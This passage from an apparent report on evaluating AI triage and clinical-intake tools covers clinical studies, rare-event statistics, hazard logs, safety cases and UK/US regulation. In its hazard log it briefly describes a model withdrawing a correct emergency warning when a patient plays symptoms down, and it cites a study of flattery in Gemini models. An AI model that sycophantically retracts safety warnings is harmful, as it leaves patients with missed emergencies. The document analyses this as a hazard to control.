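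Results from another telemedicine service show how much the agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic, patients first answer questions in a structured chat, and an AI system then makes recommendations if it is confident enough. It makes them in about 80% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, 2025) compared the system's advice with the physicians' final decisions in 461 visits and found full agreement in only 57%.

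Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, the raters tended to prefer the AI's advice. The AI followed antibiotic guidelines more strictly and was better at picking up red flags, such as eye pain in someone who wears contact lenses. The physicians were better at judging symptoms in conversation. A doctor could tell, for example, that a Covid patient's "shortness of breath" was minor congestion, where the AI might have sent the patient to the emergency department.

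The physicians could see the AI's recommendations, but the researchers do not know whether they read them. Some physicians may therefore have agreed with the AI because its recommendations influenced them, while others may have disagreed without reading its advice. K Health, which makes the system, paid for the study.

### A model that checks the clinician

The largest body of evidence on what clinicians do with a model's advice comes from Kenya, where Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship and works without a doctor present. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The tool never talks to the patient, so evidence from its use can't test premise 4, but it is relevant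 to premise 5, that somebody catches the model's errors.

In the first version, the officer had to press a button to get advice. The second, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically as the officer fills in the record. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer may ignore. The officer must read a red alert before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the second version. Independent physicians read visit records and marked the errors.

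| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by about 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% reduction, the physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of the visits without the tool. The same calculation for treatment gives errors in more than half of those visits. These rates are so high that many of the errors probably would not have harmed the patient.

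The physicians could also judge only what was in the record. A tool that reminds an officer to write down a missing detail will therefore lower the number of history-taking errors they find, even if the officer had already asked the patient about it.

The measured benefits were larger when GPT-4.1, rather than physicians, graded the visits, with 22% fewer treatment errors and 19% fewer diagnostic errors. This difference is a small reason for caution about tests in which one language model judges another.

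The benefit to patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Penda had also trained its staff to use the tool and encouraged them to do so, which increased the tool's effect, so a clinic that simply installed it might see less benefit.

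### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a trial of the second version, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

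Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

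The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from comments on a record. They say a large effect is now unlikely but a small one is still possible.

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had used the tool. The tool improved the records, as in Korom's study, but patients did not measurably benefit within two weeks. Ratings of records are therefore a poor substitute for patient outcomes, and most studies of pre-diagnosis have only ratings.

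The 27 hospitalisations and six deaths during the trial were too few to compare safety between the groups, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Staff had also excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, as in Boston. The abstract describes the tool as safe, but the more careful wording in the discussion is better. It states that a lack of difference between the groups "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence".

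### Does the clinician catch the error?

An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), examined the model's mistakes directly. Trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers used the first version, and found harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

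The officers adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42, so if they are supposed to be the safeguard, they failed in 58% of cases. They rejected or ignored the advice in the other 48.

The officers acted on the tool's good advice less often than on its harmful advice. Their original notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the tool helped to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of them (22%). In 362 visits, the officer kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool. Overall, the tool still prevented more harm than it added (118 visits against 67), so a tool can improve care on balance even when its supervisors let most of its harmful advice through.

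But the 58% includes cases in which the officer would probably have done the same without the tool. The researchers later checked the cases with major concerns and found that most were omissions, typically where the officer had already written down a wrong test or treatment and the tool endorsed it. An officer who then carried on was counted as having adopted harmful advice. In those cases the model failed to catch the human's error, which is the reverse of premise 5. The labels also involved judgement, and a single reviewer supplied 10 of the 37 major concerns.

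Findings of harm also depend on who checks. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team had audited 100 cases from the first version, of which it could score 99, and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice were harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be below one in a thousand. The two groups may have seen somewhat different outputs, but more likely they had different standards for what counts as harmful.

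Reviewers found no adverse outcomes among the 67 patients whose officers had followed harmful advice. This is limited evidence that the tool is safe, because most primary care patients recover even after a poor decision, and the study had no comparison group.

The randomised trial adds evidence on the second version. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 safe and appropriate and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 82 alerts that were not rated safe and appropriate, the other 634 concerned sound advice, so the most common failure was ignoring the model when it was right.

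Agweyu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for this, based on the first version of the tool. When it suggested drugs or tests that the clinics did not have, officers lost confidence in it and may have ignored its better suggestions. It also misread local abbreviations, and in one note it interpreted "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

So premise 5 can fail because a clinician trusts the model too much and passes on its errors, or trusts it too little and gets no benefit from it. More warnings don't solve both problems. Penda's developers found that the tool at first raised too many red alerts about details missing from the patient's history. They thought the alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' work too much, so they made the threshold more lenient. Such an alert might have caught a missing detail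 like how quickly a headache came on.

The review of red alerts could not detect that kind of failure, because an incomplete history that gets a green tick raises no red alert.

None of the Kenyan studies can show how often the advice itself changed an officer's mind for the worse. That requires an experiment in which researchers randomly give clinicians correct advice, wrong advice or none on the same cases. Comparing wrong advice with none would measure over-reliance directly. The cases would have to be simulated, because researchers could not ethically give clinicians wrong advice about real patients, and vignettes are well suited to this question.

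Clinicians may also find it harder to oversee a model in pre-diagnosis than in Penda's clinics. Penda's officers had already examined the patient and written down their own view when the tool commented, so they could compare the advice with it. In one case where this worked well, reported by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer in Nairobi named Njeri found an infant's heart defect with the tool's help, and said she would have missed it on any other day. With a system like PreA, the clinician reads the model's suggested diagnosis before meeting the patient, and may then ask only the questions that fit it. A clinic could reduce that risk by showing the clinician the patient's answers first, and the suggested diagnosis only after the clinician has recorded one.

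## How much evidence rare emergencies require

None of the studies with real patients measured how often a system misses an emergency. This is hard to measure mainly because emergencies are rare among people who ask a chatbot about a symptom, so even a large study may include only a few. Testers can simulate as many emergencies as they want, but the resulting miss rate describes simulated patients rather than real ones.

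### How case mix changes the meaning of a score

A triage system's sensitivity is the share of emergencies it sends to hospital, and its specificity is the share of other cases it doesn't send. Suppose both are 90% and 10,000 people use the system, 1% of whom have an emergency.

1. Of the 10,000 users, 100 have an emergency and 9,900 do not.
2. The system catches 90% of the 100 emergencies, so it catches 90 and misses 10.
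3. It wrongly sends 10% of the other 9,900 users to hospital, which makes 990 false alarms.

The system sends 1,080 people to hospital, and only 90 of them (8.3%, or one in 12) have an emergency. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula. If *p* is the share of users with an emergency, *se* the sensitivity and *sp* the specificity, then

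share sent to hospital = *se* × *p* + (1 − *sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Here that is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, or 10.8% of users.

Now suppose a tester gives the same system 10,000 written cases, half of them emergencies.

| Result per 10,000 cases | 1% emergencies | 50% emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 90 | 4,500 |
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 500 |
| False alarms | 990 | 500 |
| Share of people sent to hospital who have an emergency | 8.3% | 90% |
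| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both columns, so it doesn't show the difference between them. It can also be high for a useless system. One that never sent anybody to hospital would score 50% on the test bank and 99% among real users.

A test bank with many emergencies is still a sensible way to measure sensitivity, so Verily had good reason to make just over half of its cases urgent. Testers can put the measured rates into the formula with a realistic value of *p* and report the result. This assumes both rates stay the same outside the test, which may not be true. ChatGPT Health caught every textbook emergency but missed most of the asthma cases, so its sensitivity depended on which emergencies the researchers included.

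When emergencies are rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on specificity. If 100 of 10,000 users have an emergency, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 90 of them and produces 990 false alarms. Raising sensitivity to 99% would catch nine more emergencies and leave the number of false alarms unchanged. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms to 99, and nearly half the people sent to hospital would then have an emergency.

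### When a needless hospital visit is worth it

Whether 990 false alarms are too many depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Sending a patient to hospital is the better choice when the chance of an emergency is above *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, this escalation threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The ratio of 200 is an assumption, and choosing it depends on values as much as on medicine.

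The average user in the example has a 1% chance of an emergency, which is above the threshold, so if nobody could tell the users apart, sending everyone to hospital would be better than sending no one. Counting each needless visit as one unit of harm and each missed emergency as 200 gives these totals.

| Policy for 10,000 users | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
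| Send no one | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Send everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Use the system | 10 | 990 | 2,990 |

The system does much better than either simple policy. Of the 8,920 people it does not send to hospital, 10 have an emergency, a risk of 0.11% each, well below the threshold. If its sensitivity were 50%, that risk would be 0.56%, and sending everyone would be slightly better.

Sending everyone means 99 needless visits for each real emergency. The calculation also makes this policy look better than it is, because it assumes that each needless visit does the same harm however many there are. But 9,900 extra patients would fill the emergency department and delay treatment for the 100 who need it. Even a doubling of *F* would raise the threshold to about 1%, and sending everyone would then be hardly better than sending no one.

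### What zero events can rule out

These examples assume a sensitivity. A real study estimates it by counting misses, and small studies often find none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple formula, often called the rule of three, for surgeons who reported no complications after keyhole operations. If none of *n* patients has an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

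The rule follows from a short calculation. Let *q* be the true rate of the event.

1. The chance that one patient avoids the event is 1 − *q*, so the chance that *n* independent patients all avoid it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.
2. The upper limit is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*.

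In the Boston clinic, supervisors stopped none of the chats with the 98 patients in the final analysis, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/98, or about 3%. A system that should be stopped in 300 of every 10,000 chats could therefore have produced the same result, though the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that using the rule to assign frequencies to side effects nobody has seen can make them look more common than they are.

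The same paper notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, each with its own *n*. About half of the Boston participants were 50 or older, so the limit for them alone is about 6%.

Also, *n* must count only patients who could have had the event, which for missed emergencies means patients with an emergency. The Boston study had none or almost none, so the rule sets no useful limit on how often emergencies are missed.

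A count of zero events is also informative only if researchers looked for the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The PreA trial analysed 2,069 people, but its researchers did not look for missed emergencies, so dividing three by 2,069 would not give an upper limit on how often they occurred.

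### Three hundred emergencies without a miss

The rule also gives the size of study needed. To show that a system catches at least 99% of emergencies, a study has to bring the upper limit for the system's miss rate down to 1%. Setting 3/*n* = 0.01 gives *n* = 300, so the system must handle about 300 emergencies without missing any. Including that many takes about 30,000 users if 1% of them have an emergency, and about 300,000 if 0.1% do.

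Researchers would also have to find out what happened to nearly every participant, since any missed emergency would be among the people the system did not send to hospital. Follow-up on that scale is difficult. In the SymptomAI study, 13,917 people completed a conversation, but the researchers had a usable diagnosis for only 1,228 of them. At a rate of 1%, there would be about 139 emergencies in the full group and about 12 among those with a diagnosis.

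Even a very good system would often fail a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of handling 300 emergencies without a miss. A system that misses only 0.1% would still fail about a quarter of the time. A study can allow for bad luck by including more emergencies. It needs about 470 to support the same claim with one miss, and about 630 with two. The researchers have to set the study's size in advance, because adding patients after each miss until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

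Recruiting where emergencies are common reduces the number of participants needed. If 20% of the people in a hospital's waiting room had an emergency, a study could include 300 emergencies by recruiting 1,500 people. But everyone in the waiting room has already decided to come to hospital, so the sample would leave out people like the woman with the headache, who thought her problem was minor enough for a chatbot. Their emergencies may well be harder for a system to recognise.

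Written cases avoid the shortage of real emergencies, but a few dozen are not enough. Four of the six models that Cai and colleagues tested missed none of 25 urological emergencies. With fewer than 30 cases, the exact formula, *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better than the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper limit of 11% on the miss rate. The researchers ran each vignette three times, giving 75 answers per model. Treating these as 75 separate emergencies would wrongly lower the limit to 4%, since the answers cover only 25 emergencies.

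### Why ten runs are not ten patients

Repeated runs of one case tend to agree, so each new run adds less information than a new case would. The design effect measures the loss. Suppose a tester runs each case *m* times, every score has variance *σ*², and any two scores on the same case have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average of the *m* scores adds up *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances between pairs, each equal to *ρσ*²:

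variance of the average = [*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *m*² = (*σ*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The mean of *m* independent runs would have variance *σ*²/*m*. A correlation of *ρ* between runs multiplies that variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which is called the design effect. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

*ρ* is the intraclass correlation. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it as *b*/(*b* + *w*), where *b* is the variance between groups and *w* the variance within them. Medical researchers use it because patients at the same clinic resemble each other. Here, each case is a group of runs. The design effect is 1 when *ρ* is 0, so every run counts in full, and rises to *m* when *ρ* is 1, so ten runs of a case give no more information than one.

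In the Oxford simulation, the ten runs were all correct or all wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, so the variance within those 26 was zero. The variance within each of the other four was at most 0.25, so the average variance within a combination was at most 4/30 × 0.25 = 0.033. Accuracy was 57.3%, so the total variance was 0.573 × 0.427 = 0.245. The correlation between runs of the same combination, *ρ*, is therefore at least 1 − 0.033/0.245 = 0.86. This puts the design effect between 8.8 and 10, so the 300 conversations give as much information as 30 to 34 independent ones.

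With 300 independent conversations, the 95% margin of error around 57.3% would be about 6 percentage points, but with an effective sample size of 30 it is about 18. The effective size may be even smaller, because the same ten scenarios appear with all three models. A similar calculation for ChatGPT Health's 64 emergency responses, which came from four vignettes, gives an effective sample size of six or seven.

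Such high correlations are common in language models. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge ten times whether each answer in a set was correct. On a balanced set of questions, *ρ* ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More runs would hardly have helped, because the effective number of runs per case approaches 1/*ρ* as *m* grows, and this limit is only 2 when *ρ* is 0.50.

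A low correlation between responses to the same prompt also matters if there are many runs. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.15, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716. The paper reports that its original confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow.

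*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the runs for each question and then calculating the uncertainty across questions. This works well with many questions, but *GYROval* (2026) cautions that the usual statistical corrections for grouped data still understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. Both the Oxford simulation and the ChatGPT Health test have fewer groups than that.

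When a system makes no errors, testers can't estimate *ρ* because the results don't vary within or between cases. The safe assumption is that *ρ* is 1, so *n* in the rule of three should be the number of different emergencies. If a system handled thirty vignettes ten times each without a miss, its miss rate could still be almost 10%, not the 1% calculated by treating all 300 runs as independent.

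Running the same case repeatedly can reveal an error that the system makes one time in ten. But to estimate an overall rate, a tester with a fixed budget should usually write more cases, even though extra runs cost almost nothing and each new case needs clinicians to agree on the answer.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

Researchers have far fewer real patients than simulated ones, so they would like to combine results from both. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this without assuming that the simulated results are right. Suppose a developer runs a simulated patient based on each of 3,000 patient records. Another 100 patients from the same population used the system themselves, and the developer runs a simulated patient for each of them too.

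- The system chose the right disposition for 62% of the 100 real patients.
- It did so for 77% of the simulated versions of the same 100 patients.
- It did so for 80% of the 3,000 other simulated patients.

The simulation is 15 points too optimistic, but it also suggests that the 100 patients were slightly harder than average, by 3 points. The method adjusts the real result for this:

estimate = 62% + *λ* × (80% − 77%)

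The weight *λ* sets how much the estimate relies on the simulation. With *λ* = 1, as in the original method, the estimate is 65%, and with *λ* = 0 it is the 62% from real patients alone. The simulation's 15-point overestimate cancels out because it affects both simulated figures.

How much the simulation helps depends on the variance of the estimate. Let *n* be the number of real patients, *V* the variance of the real results, *W* the variance of the simulated results and *C* the covariance between them. If there are far more simulated patients than real ones, then

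variance = (*V* + *λ*²*W* − 2*λC*) / *n*

This is smallest when *λ* = *C*/*W*, which gives (*V* − *C*²/*W*) / *n*. The correlation between real and simulated results is *ρ*ₛ = *C*/√(*VW*), a different quantity from the intraclass correlation. Since *C*²/*W* equals *ρ*ₛ²*V*, the smallest possible variance is

*V* × (1 − *ρ*ₛ²) / *n*

With real patients alone, the variance would be *V*/*n*. Adding the simulation can at best multiply that variance, and therefore the number of real patients the study needs, by 1 − *ρ*ₛ².

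| Correlation between simulated and real results | Real patients needed for the precision of 1,000 real patients alone |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 |
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

The reduction in participants depends on the square of the correlation between simulated and real results, so a weakly predictive simulator lowers the number needed only slightly, however many conversations it produces. Chen, Guo and Li show that no unbiased method using the same predictions can do better in large samples. The Oxford regression slopes for relevant conditions were close to zero, so the correlation across scenarios was too. Those simulated patients would barely have reduced the number of participants the researchers needed.

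Results outside medicine are also modest. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a study that added 100,000 language-model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35.

With few real patients, the method can even make the estimate worse, because the researchers have to estimate *λ* from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the error this adds outweighs the benefit of the simulation. For data that follow a bell curve, the simulation helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.14 with 50 real patients and 0.24 with 20.

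Rare events are harder still, because predictions must be more accurate to help. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, calculates how accurate they must be when *λ* is fixed at 1. For an outcome that affects half of all people, predictions help if they are wrong less than 25% of the time. For one that affects 10%, the limit is about 9.5%, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 1% for an outcome that affects 1%.

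Choosing the best *λ* removes that cut-off, but even an accurate simulation can be of little help when harm is rare. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts 90% of the cases in which a system harms a real patient, and 90% of those in which it does not. If harm occurs in half of all cases, *ρ*ₛ² is 0.64, and the simulation reduces the number of real patients needed by 64%. If harm occurs in 1% of cases, most of the simulation's warnings are false alarms, so *ρ*ₛ² is only 0.066 and the reduction is about 7%.

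## Safety assurance before clinical use

Few developers can afford a study large enough to show that a tool almost never misses an emergency. So before real patients depend on it, the developer and the clinic need both a good score and evidence that they have worked out how the tool could hurt someone, added a safeguard against each danger, and arranged to find out quickly if a safeguard fails. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have worked this way for decades, and health regulators ask for much of the same evidence.

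### Intended use, hazard, control and residual risk

The intended use states who will use a tool, for what purpose and under what conditions. Everything else in the safety work depends on it. Take an invented tool for a clinic like the one in Boston:

- Adults who have booked an appointment within two days answer its questions by text at home.
- It writes a summary, which the clinician reads before the visit.
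- If an answer contains a red flag, it tells the patient to seek emergency care and alerts a nurse at the clinic.
- It does not suggest diagnoses to the patient.

A hazard is anything that could harm a patient, such as the tool failing to ask about a haemorrhage. A control is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place, and depends on how bad the harm would be and how often it would happen. The developer records all of these in a hazard log and updates it as they learn more.

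### A hazard log for the intake tool

| Hazard | Likely cause | Control | Evidence that the control works | Can simulated patients supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool never asks about a red flag | The patient leaves it out, and the model settles early on a harmless cause | Software asks fixed red-flag questions for each complaint, and the summary lists any without an answer | The share of chats in which each question gets a usable answer | Partly: they show whether the tool asks, but not whether real people understand the question |
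| The tool withdraws a correct warning | The patient plays the symptom down and the model agrees | Once a red flag appears, only a clinician can clear it | Chats in which patients use arguments the developers did not prepare for | Mostly, though not whether a real patient then goes to hospital |
| The summary omits a symptom | The model shortens a long chat and drops a detail | Software copies red-flag answers word for word, and the summary links to the transcript | Clinicians' comparison of summaries with transcripts | Partly: testers know every fact in the script, but real chats may ramble more |
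| A model update changes the tool's behaviour | The supplier replaces or retires the model | The clinic stays on a fixed version until the developer has rerun every test, and can switch back | Results from both versions on the same cases, then results in use | Mostly, for faults that the test cases cover |
| An urgent alert reaches nobody | It arrives at night, or the nurse is busy | The tool tells the patient to act without waiting for a call, and a second person gets the alert after ten minutes | Drills at the quietest and busiest hours | Partly: a simulated patient can set off the alert, but real staff have to respond |

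A fixed question that covers only when a headache began could miss a sudden onset. Asking "How long did the pain take to reach its worst?", with seconds, minutes and hours as choices, would be more likely to reveal it.

Some safety controls create new hazards. If only a clinician can clear a red flag, a patient who tapped the wrong answer may go to hospital unnecessarily. The tool could ask every patient to confirm a red-flag answer once, but a frightened patient might then withdraw a true one. The developer has to choose which error to risk, and the hazard log should record that choice and any over-triage it causes.

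A developer may also use a language model to read the test chats and find failures. This judge needs to be checked on each hazard separately, because an average score would hide a weakness on a hazard in the log that the judge is meant to detect. Lim and colleagues tried six models as judges, and all six scored a perfect F1 on cases in which the patient disagreed with the summary. When the patient asked a question about the symptom under discussion, one of the six scored only 0.80. Two scored below 0.85 in gynaecology.

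Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6*, by a company that trains clinical safety staff, describes widespread confusion over the "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns in the NHS hazard log template. If a developer counts the clinician's visit as an existing control, the initial risk looks low, and the developer may not test whether clinicians catch what the tool missed.

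### How much the clinician has to catch

Suppose 20,000 patients a year use the intake tool, and 40 of them have an emergency that the booking staff did not recognise. Both figures are assumptions.

1. Without the tool, clinicians ask the decisive question in 95% of these cases, so they miss 2 of the 40.
2. With the tool, the software fails to get the decisive answer in 10% of cases, which leaves 4.
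3. Clinicians who have read the summary fail to ask about it in 25% of those 4 cases, so 1 emergency goes unrecognised.

The tool has halved the number of missed emergencies. But a tidy summary may make a clinician less likely to ask. If clinicians failed to ask in 75% of the 4 cases, they would miss 3, and patients would be safer without the tool. Let *o* be the share of emergencies in which the tool fails to get the decisive answer, *m*₁ the share of those that clinicians miss after reading the summary, and *m*₀ the share they miss without the tool. Then the tool helps only if

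*o* × *m*₁ < *m*₀

With *o* at 10% and *m*₀ at 5%, clinicians have to catch more than half of what the tool leaves out. This calculation also assumes that they act on every red flag the tool finds, which is optimistic because the Kenyan officers often ignored sound advice. Simulated patients can give a first estimate of *o*, but developers can measure *m*₁ only by studying clinicians at work. Without that measurement, they do not know whether the tool makes patients safer.

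### From the log to a safety case

A safety case turns the log into an argument. For the intake tool, the conclusion would be that it is safe enough for pre-visit use at this clinic, and the argument would need four supporting claims:

- The log covers the important ways in which the tool could harm patients.
- Each control works.
- Patients face no more risk than they would under usual care.
- The clinic would notice a failure and could stop the tool in time.

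Tests with simulated patients can uncover hazards that nobody had listed and show that a safety control works in the software. They provide little evidence about risk under usual care.

A safety case can also go wrong because its writers already believe the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A clinic can reduce this risk by asking someone with no stake in the tool to look for evidence against each claim.

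### Five stages and when to stop

No regulator prescribes exactly the following sequence, and the criteria are suggestions. Each stage exposes patients to slightly more risk than the last, so the team needs to write down in advance its reason for starting each stage and its rule for stopping.

| Stage | Begin when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated testing | The intended use and a first hazard log exist, and clinicians have agreed the right disposition for each case | A control fails, or the upper confidence limit for under-triage exceeds the limit |
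| Silent running beside usual care | The version that the clinic will use has passed its simulated tests | A real chat reveals a hazard missing from the log, or the tool misses an emergency that staff caught |
| Supervised use | Summaries match transcripts, and staff have practised responding to alerts | Supervisors correct safety advice more often than the limit allows, or the tool contributes to serious harm |
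| Randomised trial | Supervisors rarely need to correct the tool, and the team has published its protocol | An independent committee finds more harm among patients who use the tool |
| Monitored release | Patients in the trial did at least as well as under usual care | Missed emergencies exceed the expected number, or the model changes without a retest |

Silent running means that the tool produces its output but nobody acts on it. It suits software that reads scans, which needs only the image. An intake tool has to talk to the patient, so it can't be hidden from them. A developer could run it on recordings of calls to a nurse line, but that would test only how it interprets conversations in which someone else asked the questions. Patients could also chat with the tool while their clinicians see nothing, but its questions may still change the visit. A woman who has just been asked how fast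 her pain came on may tell her doctor, which would make usual care look better than it is. Staff also can't ethically ignore a red flag in a hidden chat, so somebody has to read every chat promptly.

During supervised use, researchers should count corrections as well as interruptions, since the Boston supervisors stopped no chats but still had to add safety advice. They should extend use in steps to unscreened patients, with a clinician ready to take over. They can follow DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early clinical evaluation of AI decision support, which includes reporting errors, how people used the system and any changes made to it during the study.

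The reporting guideline SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's protocol, and CONSORT-AI covers its published results. Both date from 2020 and include the version of the system tested among the items to report. A 2025 guideline, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice and suits much of the testing done before the trial. Following a guideline makes a study easier to judge, but it does not ensure that the study is well designed or that the tool is safe.

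Even a good trial will usually include too few emergencies to compare how often they are missed, so much of that evidence has to come after release. Suppose the clinic tolerates one missed emergency per 10,000 chats. At that rate, it would expect two in 20,000 chats, and the chance of six or more would be about 1.7%, so six would be a sensible point at which to stop. A clinic that checks every week will sometimes reach its stopping point by chance, so it needs a stricter one or a planned number of checks. It should also investigate every miss, because even one may reveal a fault in the software.

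### The rules in the UK

Two NHS standards in England require a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. A manufacturer also has to manage clinical risk throughout development and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hazard log should follow each hazard from detection to monitoring, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. The clinic has to make its own risk assessment, because the developer can't know local arrangements such as who watches the alerts at night.

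The legal force of the standards is changing. In *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service tells developers that DCB0129 is "legally required". The service also tells health organisations not to adopt technology that fails the standards. NHS England describes a weaker present duty, under which health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Laws that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and their IT suppliers. NHS England also accepts that the current standards do not deal adequately with AI, and it consulted until September 2026 on revising them.

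Clinics also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a questionnaire for suppliers that covers areas including clinical safety, data protection, security and usability. It asks suppliers of medical devices to prove that their product has a UKCA mark, the British mark of conformity, or a recognised equivalent, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*. A medical device that passes the DTAC must still meet the device rules. NHS England cut a quarter of the questions in February 2026, according to its *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*.

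The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces those rules. Manufacturers of devices in the lowest class, Class I, can declare their own compliance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body the agency set up, found that many AI products enter the market this way and that some may need outside scrutiny first. The agency has said that tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review are not devices. An intake tool that summarises patients' answers is harder to present as clerical work, because it also chooses the questions, and ours tells patients to go to hospital.

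In September 2026 the Commission recommended staged authorisation, in which new models would start under close supervision and gain fuller permission based on evidence from their use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), but acceptance alone does not change the law.

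### The rules in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose includes diagnosis or treatment, with an exception for some tools that advise professionals. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, sets four conditions for the exception. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must support a health professional without directing their judgement. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

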